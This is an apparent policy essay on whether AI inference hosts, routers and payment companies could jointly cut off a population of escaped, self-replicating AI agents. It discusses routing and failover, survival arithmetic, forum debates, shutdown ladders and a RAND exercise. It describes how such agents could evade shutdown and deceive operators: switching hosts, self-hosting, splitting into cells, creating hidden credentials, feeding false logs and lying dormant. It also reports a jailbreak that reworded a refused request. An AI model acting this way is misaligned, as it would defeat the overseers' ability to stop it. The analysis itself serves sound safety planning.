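# Could hosts, routers and payment companies cut off a population of misbehaving AI agents together?

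## How agents buy inference, and what a cutoff would involve

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly asking a language model what to do next. Many agents rely on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Agents usually buy inference step by step from an inference host, a company that runs models on its own or rented hardware and sells the output through an interface for programs. Agents often reach hosts through a model router, which sends each request to one of many hosts.

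The companies in that supply chain might also be able to slow or stop an agent population. An agent population is a large number of running copies of AI agents that share a model, a goal or an origin and act outside anyone's control or against their operators' wishes. In a coordinated cutoff, hosts, routers and payment companies would all refuse service to the same population at about the same time. The measure is meant for loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, and it works only on agents that still buy services from some company.

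Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses "open" for models with downloadable weights. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. The missing recipe makes no difference to a cutoff, because anyone with the weights and the hardware can run the model without it.

### One request and its payment

The agent itself is an ordinary program on a laptop or a rented server. It keeps the memory, which is mostly a log of the goal and every step so far, and operates tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, is one such program. Its users can buy inference through OpenRouter, which describes itself as the largest model router. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* explains how to choose among the hosts that OpenRouter routes to.

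Suppose the agent wants to rent a second server. The program combines the goal, the log and a list of its tools into one long message, adds the name of a model and an access key (in effect a long password), and sends it all to the router. The router checks the key and the customer's credit, then picks a host. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router weighs price, speed, reliability and how often each host turns requests away for lack of capacity, all measured from recent traffic. The host runs the model on the message and returns a short text through the router, such as an instruction to open a web page. The program opens the page, adds what it finds to the log, and sends the longer log for the next step. The router tends to send later steps to the same host while that host stores a copy of the conversation, which makes those steps cheaper.

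A host that refuses service stops an agent from making further decisions, but the agent's goal, log and any passwords stay on the computer where its program runs. The agent can carry on as soon as somebody sells it inference again, even from a different model. OpenRouter tells developers in its routing guide that they can switch models by changing one string of text in the request.

Payment is separate from the agent's requests and happens earlier. An OpenRouter customer opens an account with a Google or GitHub login or the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, buys credits that work with any model or host, and creates an access key. OpenRouter deducts credits as the agent works. A customer who deals directly with a host may leave a card on file instead, and some sellers of computing accept stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens that track the dollar and that their issuers can often freeze.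 The payment company sees the purchase of credit but not the requests that the credit pays for.

### Why the developer cannot switch the model off

A developer that keeps its weights private can stop its own model, because every authorised copy runs on its own machines or on those of partners under contract. The developer of an open-weight model loses that ability when it releases the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a new version of its largest model. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, noted soon afterwards that the weights, 1.7 trillion parameters in 893 gigabytes, were on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. A file of that size fits on one hard drive, although running the model takes far more expensive equipment. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy and run them without contacting DeepSeek, so those copies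 would keep working even if the company closed its own service and withdrew the public file.

Cutting the electricity or the internet in a region is a more drastic measure than a coordinated cutoff. It would reach agents that buy nothing from any host, provided that someone knew where their machines were, but it would also stop everyone else in the region. A coordinated cutoff leaves the machines and networks running and withdraws one service from particular customers, and a company that has barred the wrong customer can restore the account. Because it only withdraws a service, it cannot stop agents from self-hosting, which means running the model on hardware they control, whether bought, rented or hijacked.

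### What each company can refuse

Companies along the chain can withhold several things, which differ in how much they stop and how easily an agent can get around them.

| What the company refuses | Who can refuse it | What stops | What remains open to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account | Router, host or payment company | Everything the customer does through that account | A new account, or another company |
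| An access key | Router or host | Every program that uses that key | Another key |
| A payment method | Payment company, router or host | New purchases with that card or wallet | Credit in hand, another card, a stablecoin |
| A model | Router or host | All customers' use of that model at that company | The same weights at another host, or another model |
| All traffic from an internet address | Router or host | Every request from that address, whoever sends it | Another address |

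The measures in the lower rows affect more uninvolved customers. Withdrawing a key affects only whoever holds it, while withdrawing a popular model affects thousands of firms that have done nothing wrong. A company that refuses a whole model therefore accepts many false positives, which are legitimate customers wrongly identified as part of the agent population.

When an agent's request arrives through a router, the host's customer is ordinarily the router, so the agent has no account for the host to close. OpenRouter lets customers use their own keys for particular hosts, and a host could cancel one of those keys. Otherwise, the host has to either ask the router to act or refuse the request itself, in which case the router might send it to another host.

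### What happens when one host refuses

An agent cut off by one host can turn to another. On 1 December 2026, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page listed 25 hosts for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model released in September and aimed partly at agents. On 25 November, its *MoonshotAI* page listed 19 hosts for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 17 of them accepted the tool instructions that agents depend on. These counts exclude hosts that sell only directly. Many of the hosts are obscure. Moustafa (2026), who runs a messaging assistant partly on such models, warns in *So you want to use OpenRouter?* that a request for an earlier DeepSeek model goes to "one of ~20 companies you've mostly never heard of".

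No single host matters very much. OpenRouter also publishes how each model's traffic divides among endpoints, the separate services that hosts offer (one company may run several). The busiest endpoint handled 13.2% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words in which hosts measure text) for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 14.4% for Kimi K3.

If a request fails, OpenRouter automatically tries another of the remaining hosts, unless the customer has turned this off. According to its failover guide, OpenRouter sends the request to another host of the same model if the first host is down or out of capacity. If the message is too long for the model or a content filter refuses it, OpenRouter sends it to a different model, if the customer has listed one. OpenRouter does not normally charge for failed requests, so an agent refused by several hosts loses little except time.

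That list doesn't include a host barring a particular customer, and the effect of doing so would depend on how the host refused. If the host responded as though it were broken or full, the router would send the request to another host, as it would after any other fault. If the host instead returned an error that the router attributes to the customer, such as one for a badly formed request, the router would pass the error back to the agent. The agent's program could then resend the request with that host on its ignore list, a setting OpenRouter provides for ordinary customers who are unhappy with a host's quality. Either kind of refusal would probably delay the agent by seconds.

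A cutoff may hurt the host more. OpenRouter stops sending traffic to a host whose errors far exceed those of the model's other hosts, until it recovers. A host that refused a large population of agents by returning error messages could therefore look unreliable and lose honest customers too, which gives it a commercial reason not to act first.

Changing hosts can make an agent perform worse, because the same weights perform differently on different hosts. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent identical tasks to competing hosts of six open models, forcing each request to a single host so that the router could not redirect it. On multi-step arithmetic, the hosts of one Llama model from Meta scored from 40% to 75%. An agent forced from a good host to a poor one might make more mistakes, but it would still be running. The researchers repeated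 their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The best choice of host had changed in some cases, partly because hosts had left the market or begun limiting requests, so programs that buy inference already have to cope with losing hosts.

The router is a far better place to refuse service, at least in principle, because a refusal there could cut selected accounts off from every host behind it. In August 2025 a database failure cut off all of OpenRouter's users for roughly 50 minutes, and OpenRouter acknowledges that its fallbacks failed too. A deliberate refusal by OpenRouter would reach a growing share of the market. OpenRouter (2026) reported in August that it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. On 16 November Hugging Face replaced its own router for language models with OpenRouter's, which spreads requests over more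 than 80 hosts (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces to make open-weight models easy to run*). Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, reported a deal that would put the router and a large payment company under one owner.

An agent can do without a router company, though, by opening accounts with several hosts and running its own routing software. LiteLLM's *Router*, for example, has built-in retries and fallbacks across hosts. Nous Research's Hermes Agent has a setting for switching to a different supplier when the main one fails. A cutoff by the largest router alone would stop only the agents that had made no such arrangements. To stop the others, enough hosts would have to refuse service together that an agent's fallback hosts refused too.

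### An invented population of 10,000 agents

A hypothetical population of 10,000 agents helps to show what "enough" means. In it, 9,000 agents buy inference from hosts, directly or through a router, and 1,000 are self-hosted. Nobody has counted a real population of this kind, so these numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

If one host acts alone, the agents it serves move elsewhere at once, and all 10,000 keep running. Even the busiest endpoint would serve only about 1,200 of the 9,000 if they were spread across the market the way ordinary traffic for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is.

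When many companies act together, the result depends first on coverage, the share of hosted agents that participating companies both identify and serve. If the companies identify 90% of the 9,000 hosted agents and serve 90% of those, coverage is 81%. The cutoff then stops 7,290 agents and misses 1,710. Including the 1,000 that never bought inference, 2,710 agents remain, so the surviving share, the fraction of the population still running after the cutoff, is about 27%.

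Delay lets more agents survive the cutoff. The delay runs from the moment agents could notice a response until the companies refuse service, and agents can use that time to leave. If 1,000 of the hosted agents switch to self-hosting during the delay, only 8,000 remain within the cutoff's reach. With the same 81% coverage, it stops 6,480 of them, and the surviving share rises to about 35%. These figures also assume that stopped agents do not come back under new names.

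A successful cutoff therefore has to meet five conditions:

1. **Identify.** Companies have to tell the agents from legitimate customers, with few false positives.
2. **Share.** What one company learns has to reach the others in a form they can use, such as a blocklist, a shared and frequently updated list of identifiers that its users refuse to serve.
3. **Authorise.** Someone has to have the legal right to order the refusal, or the companies have to have the right to refuse on their own account.
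4. **Act quickly.** The delay has to be shorter than the time the agents need to find other hosts or hardware of their own.
5. **Leave few survivors.** The agents that remain have to be too few to do serious harm or to rebuild the population.

Companies could get the first four right and still fail on the fifth, because it depends on how many agents were self-hosting before anyone acted. In the example, a perfect, instant cutoff leaves 1,000 agents running, a tenth of the population. If half the population had been self-hosted at the start, the same cutoff would have left 5,000.

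## The dispute over whether a cutoff would work

People disagree about whether anyone could stop escaped AI agents, partly because they define success differently. Some would call a response a success if it made the population much smaller. Others would call it a failure if any agents survived, because survivors can copy themselves. A cutoff that left 2,710 of 10,000 agents running would be a success by the first definition and a failure by the second.

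Most of the argument has been about hardware that agents might buy or rent, or about cutting electricity or the internet, and little has been about the companies that sell inference. The reasoning also applies to a coordinated cutoff, though not always as strongly.

### The 2024 exchange on autonomous replication

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) describes an agent that copies itself between computers and adapts to avoid shutdown. To reproduce, it opens an account with a cloud company, pays for a virtual machine, installs its weights there and starts the copy. It mainly needs enough money to pay for computing. If a graphics processor (GPU, a type of chip used to run AI models) rents for $1 an hour, an agent that can earn $1 an hour without interruption can keep itself running, and the number of copies can grow roughly exponentially until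 something limits it.

Segerie thought it would probably be too late to act once someone had released or leaked a model with these abilities, because people would already be sharing the weights through file-sharing networks. Restarting every machine at every cloud company would not be enough, since individuals could launch the model again and agents could lie dormant on local computers. Shutting down the internet would eventually starve the cities that depend on it for deliveries. The agents could spread again if they survived in just one place, and Segerie called them "unkillable". He allowed that early versions might be dumb enough for society to stop.

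Segerie's agents host themselves from the start by renting a machine and installing the weights, so they would never be customers of an inference host. A coordinated cutoff would miss them unless the companies that rent out GPUs also took part.

One reader of the essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, replied that he thought the opposite. He argued that such agents would have to live at the fringes of society and constantly evade people trying to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would have to fool the police and everyone else who might notice. He thought a superintelligence could do all this, but a model of roughly human ability probably could not. He worried more about misaligned models that people deliberately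 deploy in sensitive jobs.

Later in the thread, someone pointed out that a large population of agents would command more skilled labour than any human organisation ever had. He replied that more labour would make the agents easier to detect and therefore easier to shut down. He also thought it would be hard to stop agents from getting money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. If governments could agree to slow AI development sharply, he expected they could also agree to throttle rogue agents.

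Another participant agreed that coordination would reduce the risk, but thought that fully cutting off the agents might be much harder than slowing down the AI companies. Others doubted that anyone would try hard enough. One of them put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at about 60%.

Hjalmar Wijk made the fullest case for doubting that a cutoff would work, in forum comments collected in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*. He assumed that the agents already had money. They would still have to get GPUs, set them up and maintain them (if they did not rent from a cloud company), and evade the people looking for them. Wijk pointed to the many untracked GPUs around the world, in gaming computers as well as data centres, which anyone could buy or rent with very few identity checks. Agents could recruit people to buy cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries,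 or have someone set up a fake AI start-up to place the orders. Another participant added that he had rented three servers, each with eight high-end GPUs, the week before without any identity check.

Wijk did not think a crackdown by the United States and its allies would be enough. Even if they confiscated or bought up gaming cards in bulk, other countries might keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI talent annoyed by the new controls. Some data centre operators would rent out space with few checks. If the agents could not rent space, they could put their own equipment in ordinary office buildings, where each installation would use too little power to be noticed.

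He replied to the point about visibility that the agents could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells instead of operating as one large population. Each cell would have enough labour to work out its own security, so the methods that exposed one would not expose the next. Insurgencies and hacker networks have survived heavy pressure this way. None of this seemed to him to require superhuman ability.

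Wijk's conclusion was narrower than Segerie's. He claimed only that rogue agents of about human level might be difficult to shut down *fully*, even if the world made a concerted effort. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. He did not claim that they would ever hold even 5% of all GPUs, or that they could cause serious damage with what they had.

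Wijk and the sceptic therefore hold fairly similar views, since both expect a determined response to limit the agents' scale. The sceptic conceded that buying and running hardware takes more skill than most people have, roughly that of a decent software engineer, and he did not argue that a response would catch every cell. Wijk later co-wrote an analysis of the same threat for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the analysis went well beyond his forum comment, finding no decisive barrier to agents multiplying into the thousands or millions and arguing that hidden clusters of machines would make a shutdown impractical.

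Agents have become much more capable since the 2024 exchange, so a lack of engineering skill now protects people less. The market for inference has also grown, so agents no longer need their own GPU to get started. This strengthens the case that a cutoff would work, because an agent that buys inference for every decision has to keep dealing with companies that can refuse it, whereas one that buys a gaming card deals with the seller once. But it also gives a new population an easy way to grow before it has any hardware.

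### How long a partial cutoff would help

A partial cutoff is worth less if the survivors can quickly replace the agents they lost. If they double at a steady rate, the time they need to return to their old number is

time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ surviving share).

Assume, only for illustration, that the surviving agents double in number every two weeks. If 27% survived the cutoff, the population would return to its original size in about 26 days. If the companies left only 5% running, that would take about 60 days. Stopping the additional 22% of the original population would delay recovery by about a month.

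The calculation understates the case for a cutoff because it assumes that the agents can grow as easily afterwards as before. If hosts keep refusing them, they have to find hardware for every new copy, and the doubling time might increase from weeks to many months. Investigators who have just seized or blocked most of the accounts can also do a lot in a month. But the hosts would have to keep recognising the agents under new names for as long as the danger lasted, which is harder than refusing them for one evening.

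Commenters on Segerie's post also disagreed about how much a population of rogue agents could grow. One argued that companies would deploy agents to do the same paid work, and that competition would push the price of that work down to the cost of the computing, leaving a rogue agent no profit to spend on copies. That would limit agents that earn money by working much more than agents that steal. Another commenter thought that agents good at hacking might take over most of the computers on the internet.

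### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Proposals for emergency planning have since come to include denying AI systems computing power. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from what an AI system needs to operate: data centres, networks, power and, if it acts in the physical world, robots and factories. The first step of the response, containment, takes away enough of these to stop the system operating freely. The second, neutralisation, removes the system itself.

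He sorts containment measures by how much they harm everyone else. Class 0 covers local steps that affect at most a single facility. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure and includes "compute infrastructure denial", network shutdowns and a coordinated international response. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, such as the power supply, with catastrophic side effects. No one should use a measure unless the harm from the incident is roughly as great as the harm from the measure.

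A coordinated cutoff does not fit neatly into either of the first two classes. It would involve far more than one facility, but it would withdraw service only from particular customers, whereas Gruetzemacher's examples of Class 1 measures include closing whole computing clusters or cloud regions. By his rule of proportion, companies could therefore justify a cutoff at a much lower level of danger than those closures, as long as there were few false positives.

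Gruetzemacher also distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In an accidental case, systems interact too quickly or depend on each other too tightly for people to keep up. He recommends handling these cases with circuit-breakers, which automatically interrupt the activity and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that rapidly shut down a nuclear reactor. He thinks governments and companies could build them now with little political difficulty. In an adversarial case, the AI works against the response. Here he recommends escalating deliberately, with authorisation at each step, and keeping every measure in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

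The optimism about building breakers now applies mainly to accidents, and agents that would flee a cutoff are adversaries. Gruetzemacher describes something very close to an agent population, which he calls an "ARA swarm" (after autonomous replication and adaptation), and classes it as adversarial. Its members run on cloud machines and consumer devices. Each is unsophisticated and modestly or moderately capable, but together they are hard to eradicate because they are everywhere, copy themselves and adapt. He allows for overlap between accidents and adversarial cases, and for automatic breakers against an adversary in extreme circumstances. A host could therefore still use an automatic trigger to begin a refusal, but a quick reset would be dangerous.

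If the companies restored service before anyone had removed the agents, the agents would regain the access they had before the cutoff. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that containment is easing, the program restarts the AI, which now has the experience of one failed attempt. Agents running on an open-weight model would only have to hide their goal, memory and passwords, because the weights would already be publicly available.

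Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, which he considers crucial but beyond its scope. He also warns that Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and that no single country could contain a widely distributed incident without getting foreign cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty. Wijk raised largely the same objections. Gruetzemacher shows how to choose a response once someone has found the agents and knows where they run, but the doubters question whether anyone can get that far.

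At least one company, OpenAI, is building its own system for stopping dangerous agent activity. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an AI monitor that reads the written reasoning of other agents and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It estimates that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face this year.

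The company made this estimate itself, after the fact. Still, the design handles delay sensibly, because the default under uncertainty is to pause, and nobody has to win an argument first. OpenAI also has the advantage of running the agents, reading their reasoning and controlling their machines itself. With an open-weight model, those powers are spread across many hosts, and an agent's program may be on a computer that none of them can reach. The 30-minute rule would be hard to copy across 25 competitors unless they had agreed beforehand whose alarms to act on.

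### Why each step on the ladder might fail

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both quickly and lawfully stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They describe six steps, from the most precise to the bluntest, ending with cutting power, and give a reason why each might fail.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
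|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company deploying the AI | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines that the developer does not control |
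| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside American jurisdiction |

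A coordinated cutoff belongs mostly on the ladder's second step, the voluntary withdrawal of service. The ladder does not include routers or payment companies, partly because it covers systems running in identifiable facilities. For an open-weight model, the third step has failed before the incident begins. The only remaining steps short of closing a building are detection and the withdrawal of service, so the second step is more important for open models than for closed ones.

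These early steps already show signs of trouble. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests may have been able to get around monitoring, and that some have acquired and used accounts their operators did not know about. Their main example shows how this could defeat a cutoff. A medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship and collects money disguised as consulting fees. A payment company would see an established customer paying its bills, and a host that checked the customer's identity would find it genuine.

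Several steps in a cutoff may also fail at once. A capable system could persuade or deceive the people who would order a shutdown, tamper with the computers that would carry out the order, or falsify the evidence so that nobody agrees there is an emergency. Colgan and colleagues argue that these simultaneous failures would be no coincidence, because an adversarial system would try to cause them. This is a reason not to treat backup measures as independent chances of success.

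The sixth step also has problems. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup generators. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the places where an escaped system might run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

In a footnote, Colgan and colleagues restrict their whole analysis to agents that could not quickly establish themselves elsewhere. They write that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If such an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

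Agents that buy inference can change hosts in seconds, so ordering companies to cut them off one at a time would almost certainly fail. But if all the hosts refuse them within the same few minutes, the agents need hardware that can run the model. For the largest open-weight models, that means expensive servers, which take longer to find than a new access key. Escalating gradually warns the agents at every step, so a cutoff has its best chance if nobody tries milder measures first.

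### What officials found missing in an exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how people with government experience might respond to such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The exercise is a two-hour meeting, requiring no preparation, in which 10 to 16 people play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33.

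In the first turn, the participants learned of a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

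Not knowing who was behind the attack badly hampered participants in the first turn. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could not easily do both, so they asked for a much faster way to trace an AI-enabled attack to its source.

The participants also lacked the means to do what they wanted. In every run they tried to shut down infected systems, but they did not know which systems were most at risk, whether a targeted shutdown was possible, or how to arrange one with the private companies that make and operate the machines. They wanted a response plan written in advance, backup systems for essential services, and a channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet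 systems everyone would use to coordinate. The groups' ideas for attacking the agents directly ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons.

The RAND exercise is weak evidence about whether a cutoff would succeed. Its scenario set in advance that the agents would spread and that a week would pass before anyone identified them, and it gave participants no working arrangement with inference hosts. The exercise is better evidence about the government's preparation. Experienced people with two hours to think repeatedly turned to a targeted shutdown in cooperation with companies, and found that the government had no ready way to do it.

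The participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A cutoff has the same advantage, which its supporters could emphasise more. A host can close accounts that are attacking other people's computers without knowing whether a foreign government, a criminal or nobody is directing them. Companies could therefore begin before officials had settled who was to blame, the question that held up the participants, although they would still have to decide that the accounts belonged together.

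### The drastic options

If the narrower measures fail, the remaining options are much worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, who also worked on the RAND exercise, assessed three methods that the United States might conceivably use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The paper considered only catastrophic cases in which a rogue AI had spread or was likely to spread around the world.

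The first is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, the effect on computers would be highly uncertain, because ordinary buildings shield their contents. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold. The explosions could also wreck the power grid that people would need for their own response, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate.

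The second method is to shut down the internet. The most practical way might be to disable the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that operate them are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and would probably slow traffic without stopping it. The third method is to release other AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer considers these speculative, and the new programs might also get out of control.

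Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that planning has to happen before the crisis. His paper deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so it is not direct evidence against a coordinated cutoff. He expects less destructive options to be better where specific targets can be identified.

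The last resorts are poor options, which gives both sides some support. An early, partial cutoff becomes more valuable, because stopping three quarters of the agents while the population is small could spare governments from ever considering those options. The surviving agents also become more worrying, since there may be no acceptable way to deal with them later.

### Coverage, delay and the agents already self-hosting

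Much of the remaining disagreement comes down to numbers that nobody has measured. If *c* is coverage and *h* is the share of the population self-hosting when the refusals begin, then

surviving share = 1 − *c*(1 − *h*).

A longer delay raises *h*, the self-hosted share of the population. With 95% coverage and 5% self-hosting, about 10% of the population survives the cutoff. With 50% coverage and 40% self-hosting, 70% survives. These figures are also invented, but an optimist could find the first pair reasonable and a skeptic the second.

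Those who think a cutoff would work expect the population's size to help with coverage. Thousands of agents with a common origin should leave common traces in their accounts, payments and requests, and the more they do, the more traces they leave. Wijk's cells are meant to break those links. A hundred cells of a hundred agents might look like a hundred small firms, and identifying one would reveal little about the others. But cells that share no accounts, money or methods find it harder to help one another, and nobody knows how much of that help real agents would give up. Countries that don't take part would also reduce coverage. If hosts there serve a fifth of the agents, coverage cannot exceed 80%, however good the detection is.

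A delay in the cutoff matters less because it gives agents time to change hosts than because it gives them time to find hardware of their own. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to call off an internal alarm, while the officials in RAND's story took a week to learn who was attacking them. A group of companies with a standing agreement might get closer to 30 minutes. Without an agreement, they would probably still be contacting each other while the agents were renting servers.

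The two sides disagree most about how many agents would already be self-hosting, because they imagine different agents. Segerie's agents install their own weights from the start, so refusing them inference would stop none of them. The sceptic's agents must keep paying someone for compute. A real population might start by buying inference, because it is easy, and acquire hardware as it grows richer. In that case, the same cutoff could work well in the first month and badly in the sixth.

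Setting up a cutoff might also change how many agents self-host. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment measures would deter an AI from trying to escape human control, because it would be less sure of succeeding. But an agent that had already escaped and could read about the cutoff would have a reason to get its own hardware sooner.

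## The case against creating a cutoff power

Some critics think that a power to shut down AI systems would do more harm than good, even if it worked. Many are responding to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). This duty falls on developers, not hosts, so some of the criticism does not apply to a coordinated cutoff.

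Other objections apply to hosts at least as strongly. If one host wrongly closes a customer's account today, the customer can move to another host within seconds, as an agent can. A coordinated cutoff works by removing that option, including for anyone the companies bar by mistake, so each mistake does more harm the better the companies coordinate.

### The switch as a target

O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for and defenders will have to guard. His main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. With each encrypted conversation, the chip sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that the government could use to recover the key. To protect against abuse, two agencies each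 held half of what was needed to recover it.

In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge the Clipper Chip's access field by trial and error, because the chip checked it with a code only 16 bits long. The user could then hold an encrypted conversation that the government could not read, but could not listen to other people's calls. O'Grady writes that the flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor, which isn't quite right. The Clipper Chip is better evidence that people will evade a built-in control than that outsiders will capture it. Splitting the key between two agencies did nothing to prevent the evasion.

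O'Grady points out another limit to the comparison, which is that a kill switch threatens the availability of a service rather than the confidentiality of messages, as the Clipper Chip did. He expects banks, power grids and water systems to depend on AI agents, so anyone who captured the switch could disrupt all of them. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen make a similar argument in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), and would prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilient systems. More testing would come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but making hospitals and utilities resilient would help regardless of which model the agents used.

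The argument is strongest against a law that forces companies to add remote controls to software inside their customers' systems. It is weaker when a developer runs the model on its own machines, because the developer can already turn it off. It is weaker still against a cutoff by hosts, because they routinely close accounts and cancel keys, often over unpaid bills, and a cutoff would require no change to the model.

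A cutoff power would add a shared channel between companies, which could itself become a target. Someone who could put a false entry on a blocklist might get dozens of companies to refuse service to a hospital without breaking into any of their systems. Agents might do this to discredit the list, since companies would probably stop following it after a few embarrassing mistakes.

One reply is to have several keyholders, so that no single person or company can add an entry. Suppose there are three, and each has a 5% chance of having had its key stolen and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If any two must agree, the chance that thieves hold enough keys is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder, and the chance that too few keyholders answer is about 3%, compared with 10%. Requiring all three to agree would make theft almost useless, but it would block a genuine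 cutoff about 27% of the time.

These numbers are invented and assume the failures are independent. Keyholders that use the same login software could lose their keys together, and Colgan and colleagues warned that an adversarial system would try to cause such simultaneous failures. Someone could also deceive honest keyholders with false evidence. Hosts could guard against that by checking each entry against their own records before refusing anyone, though this would cause some delay.

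### The Fable 5 shutdown

A government order can take an AI service away from its users within hours. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a powerful public model, and Mythos 5, a related model with more restricted access. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

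The government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order did not concern an escaped agent population, and a single company could carry it out. But it shows how a restriction on some customers can become a shutdown for all. A host that could not tell which accounts belonged to the agents might likewise decide that withdrawing the whole model was the safest way to comply.

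The order followed a report that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had shown the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked the models to review code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders need to do this every day, and that the order took a good tool from them without slowing attackers. Dozens of other security practitioners signed an open letter against the order, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

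Moussouris explains convincingly how defenders could be harmed, but nobody seems to have measured how many attacks succeeded because of the shutdown. Anthropic's other models remained available, and the open letter itself argued that several competing models could do the same work, so these substitutes would have limited the damage. A defender wrongly barred in a coordinated cutoff would have fewer substitutes, because the companies selling them would be refusing that defender too.

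### Customers who depend on the same hosts

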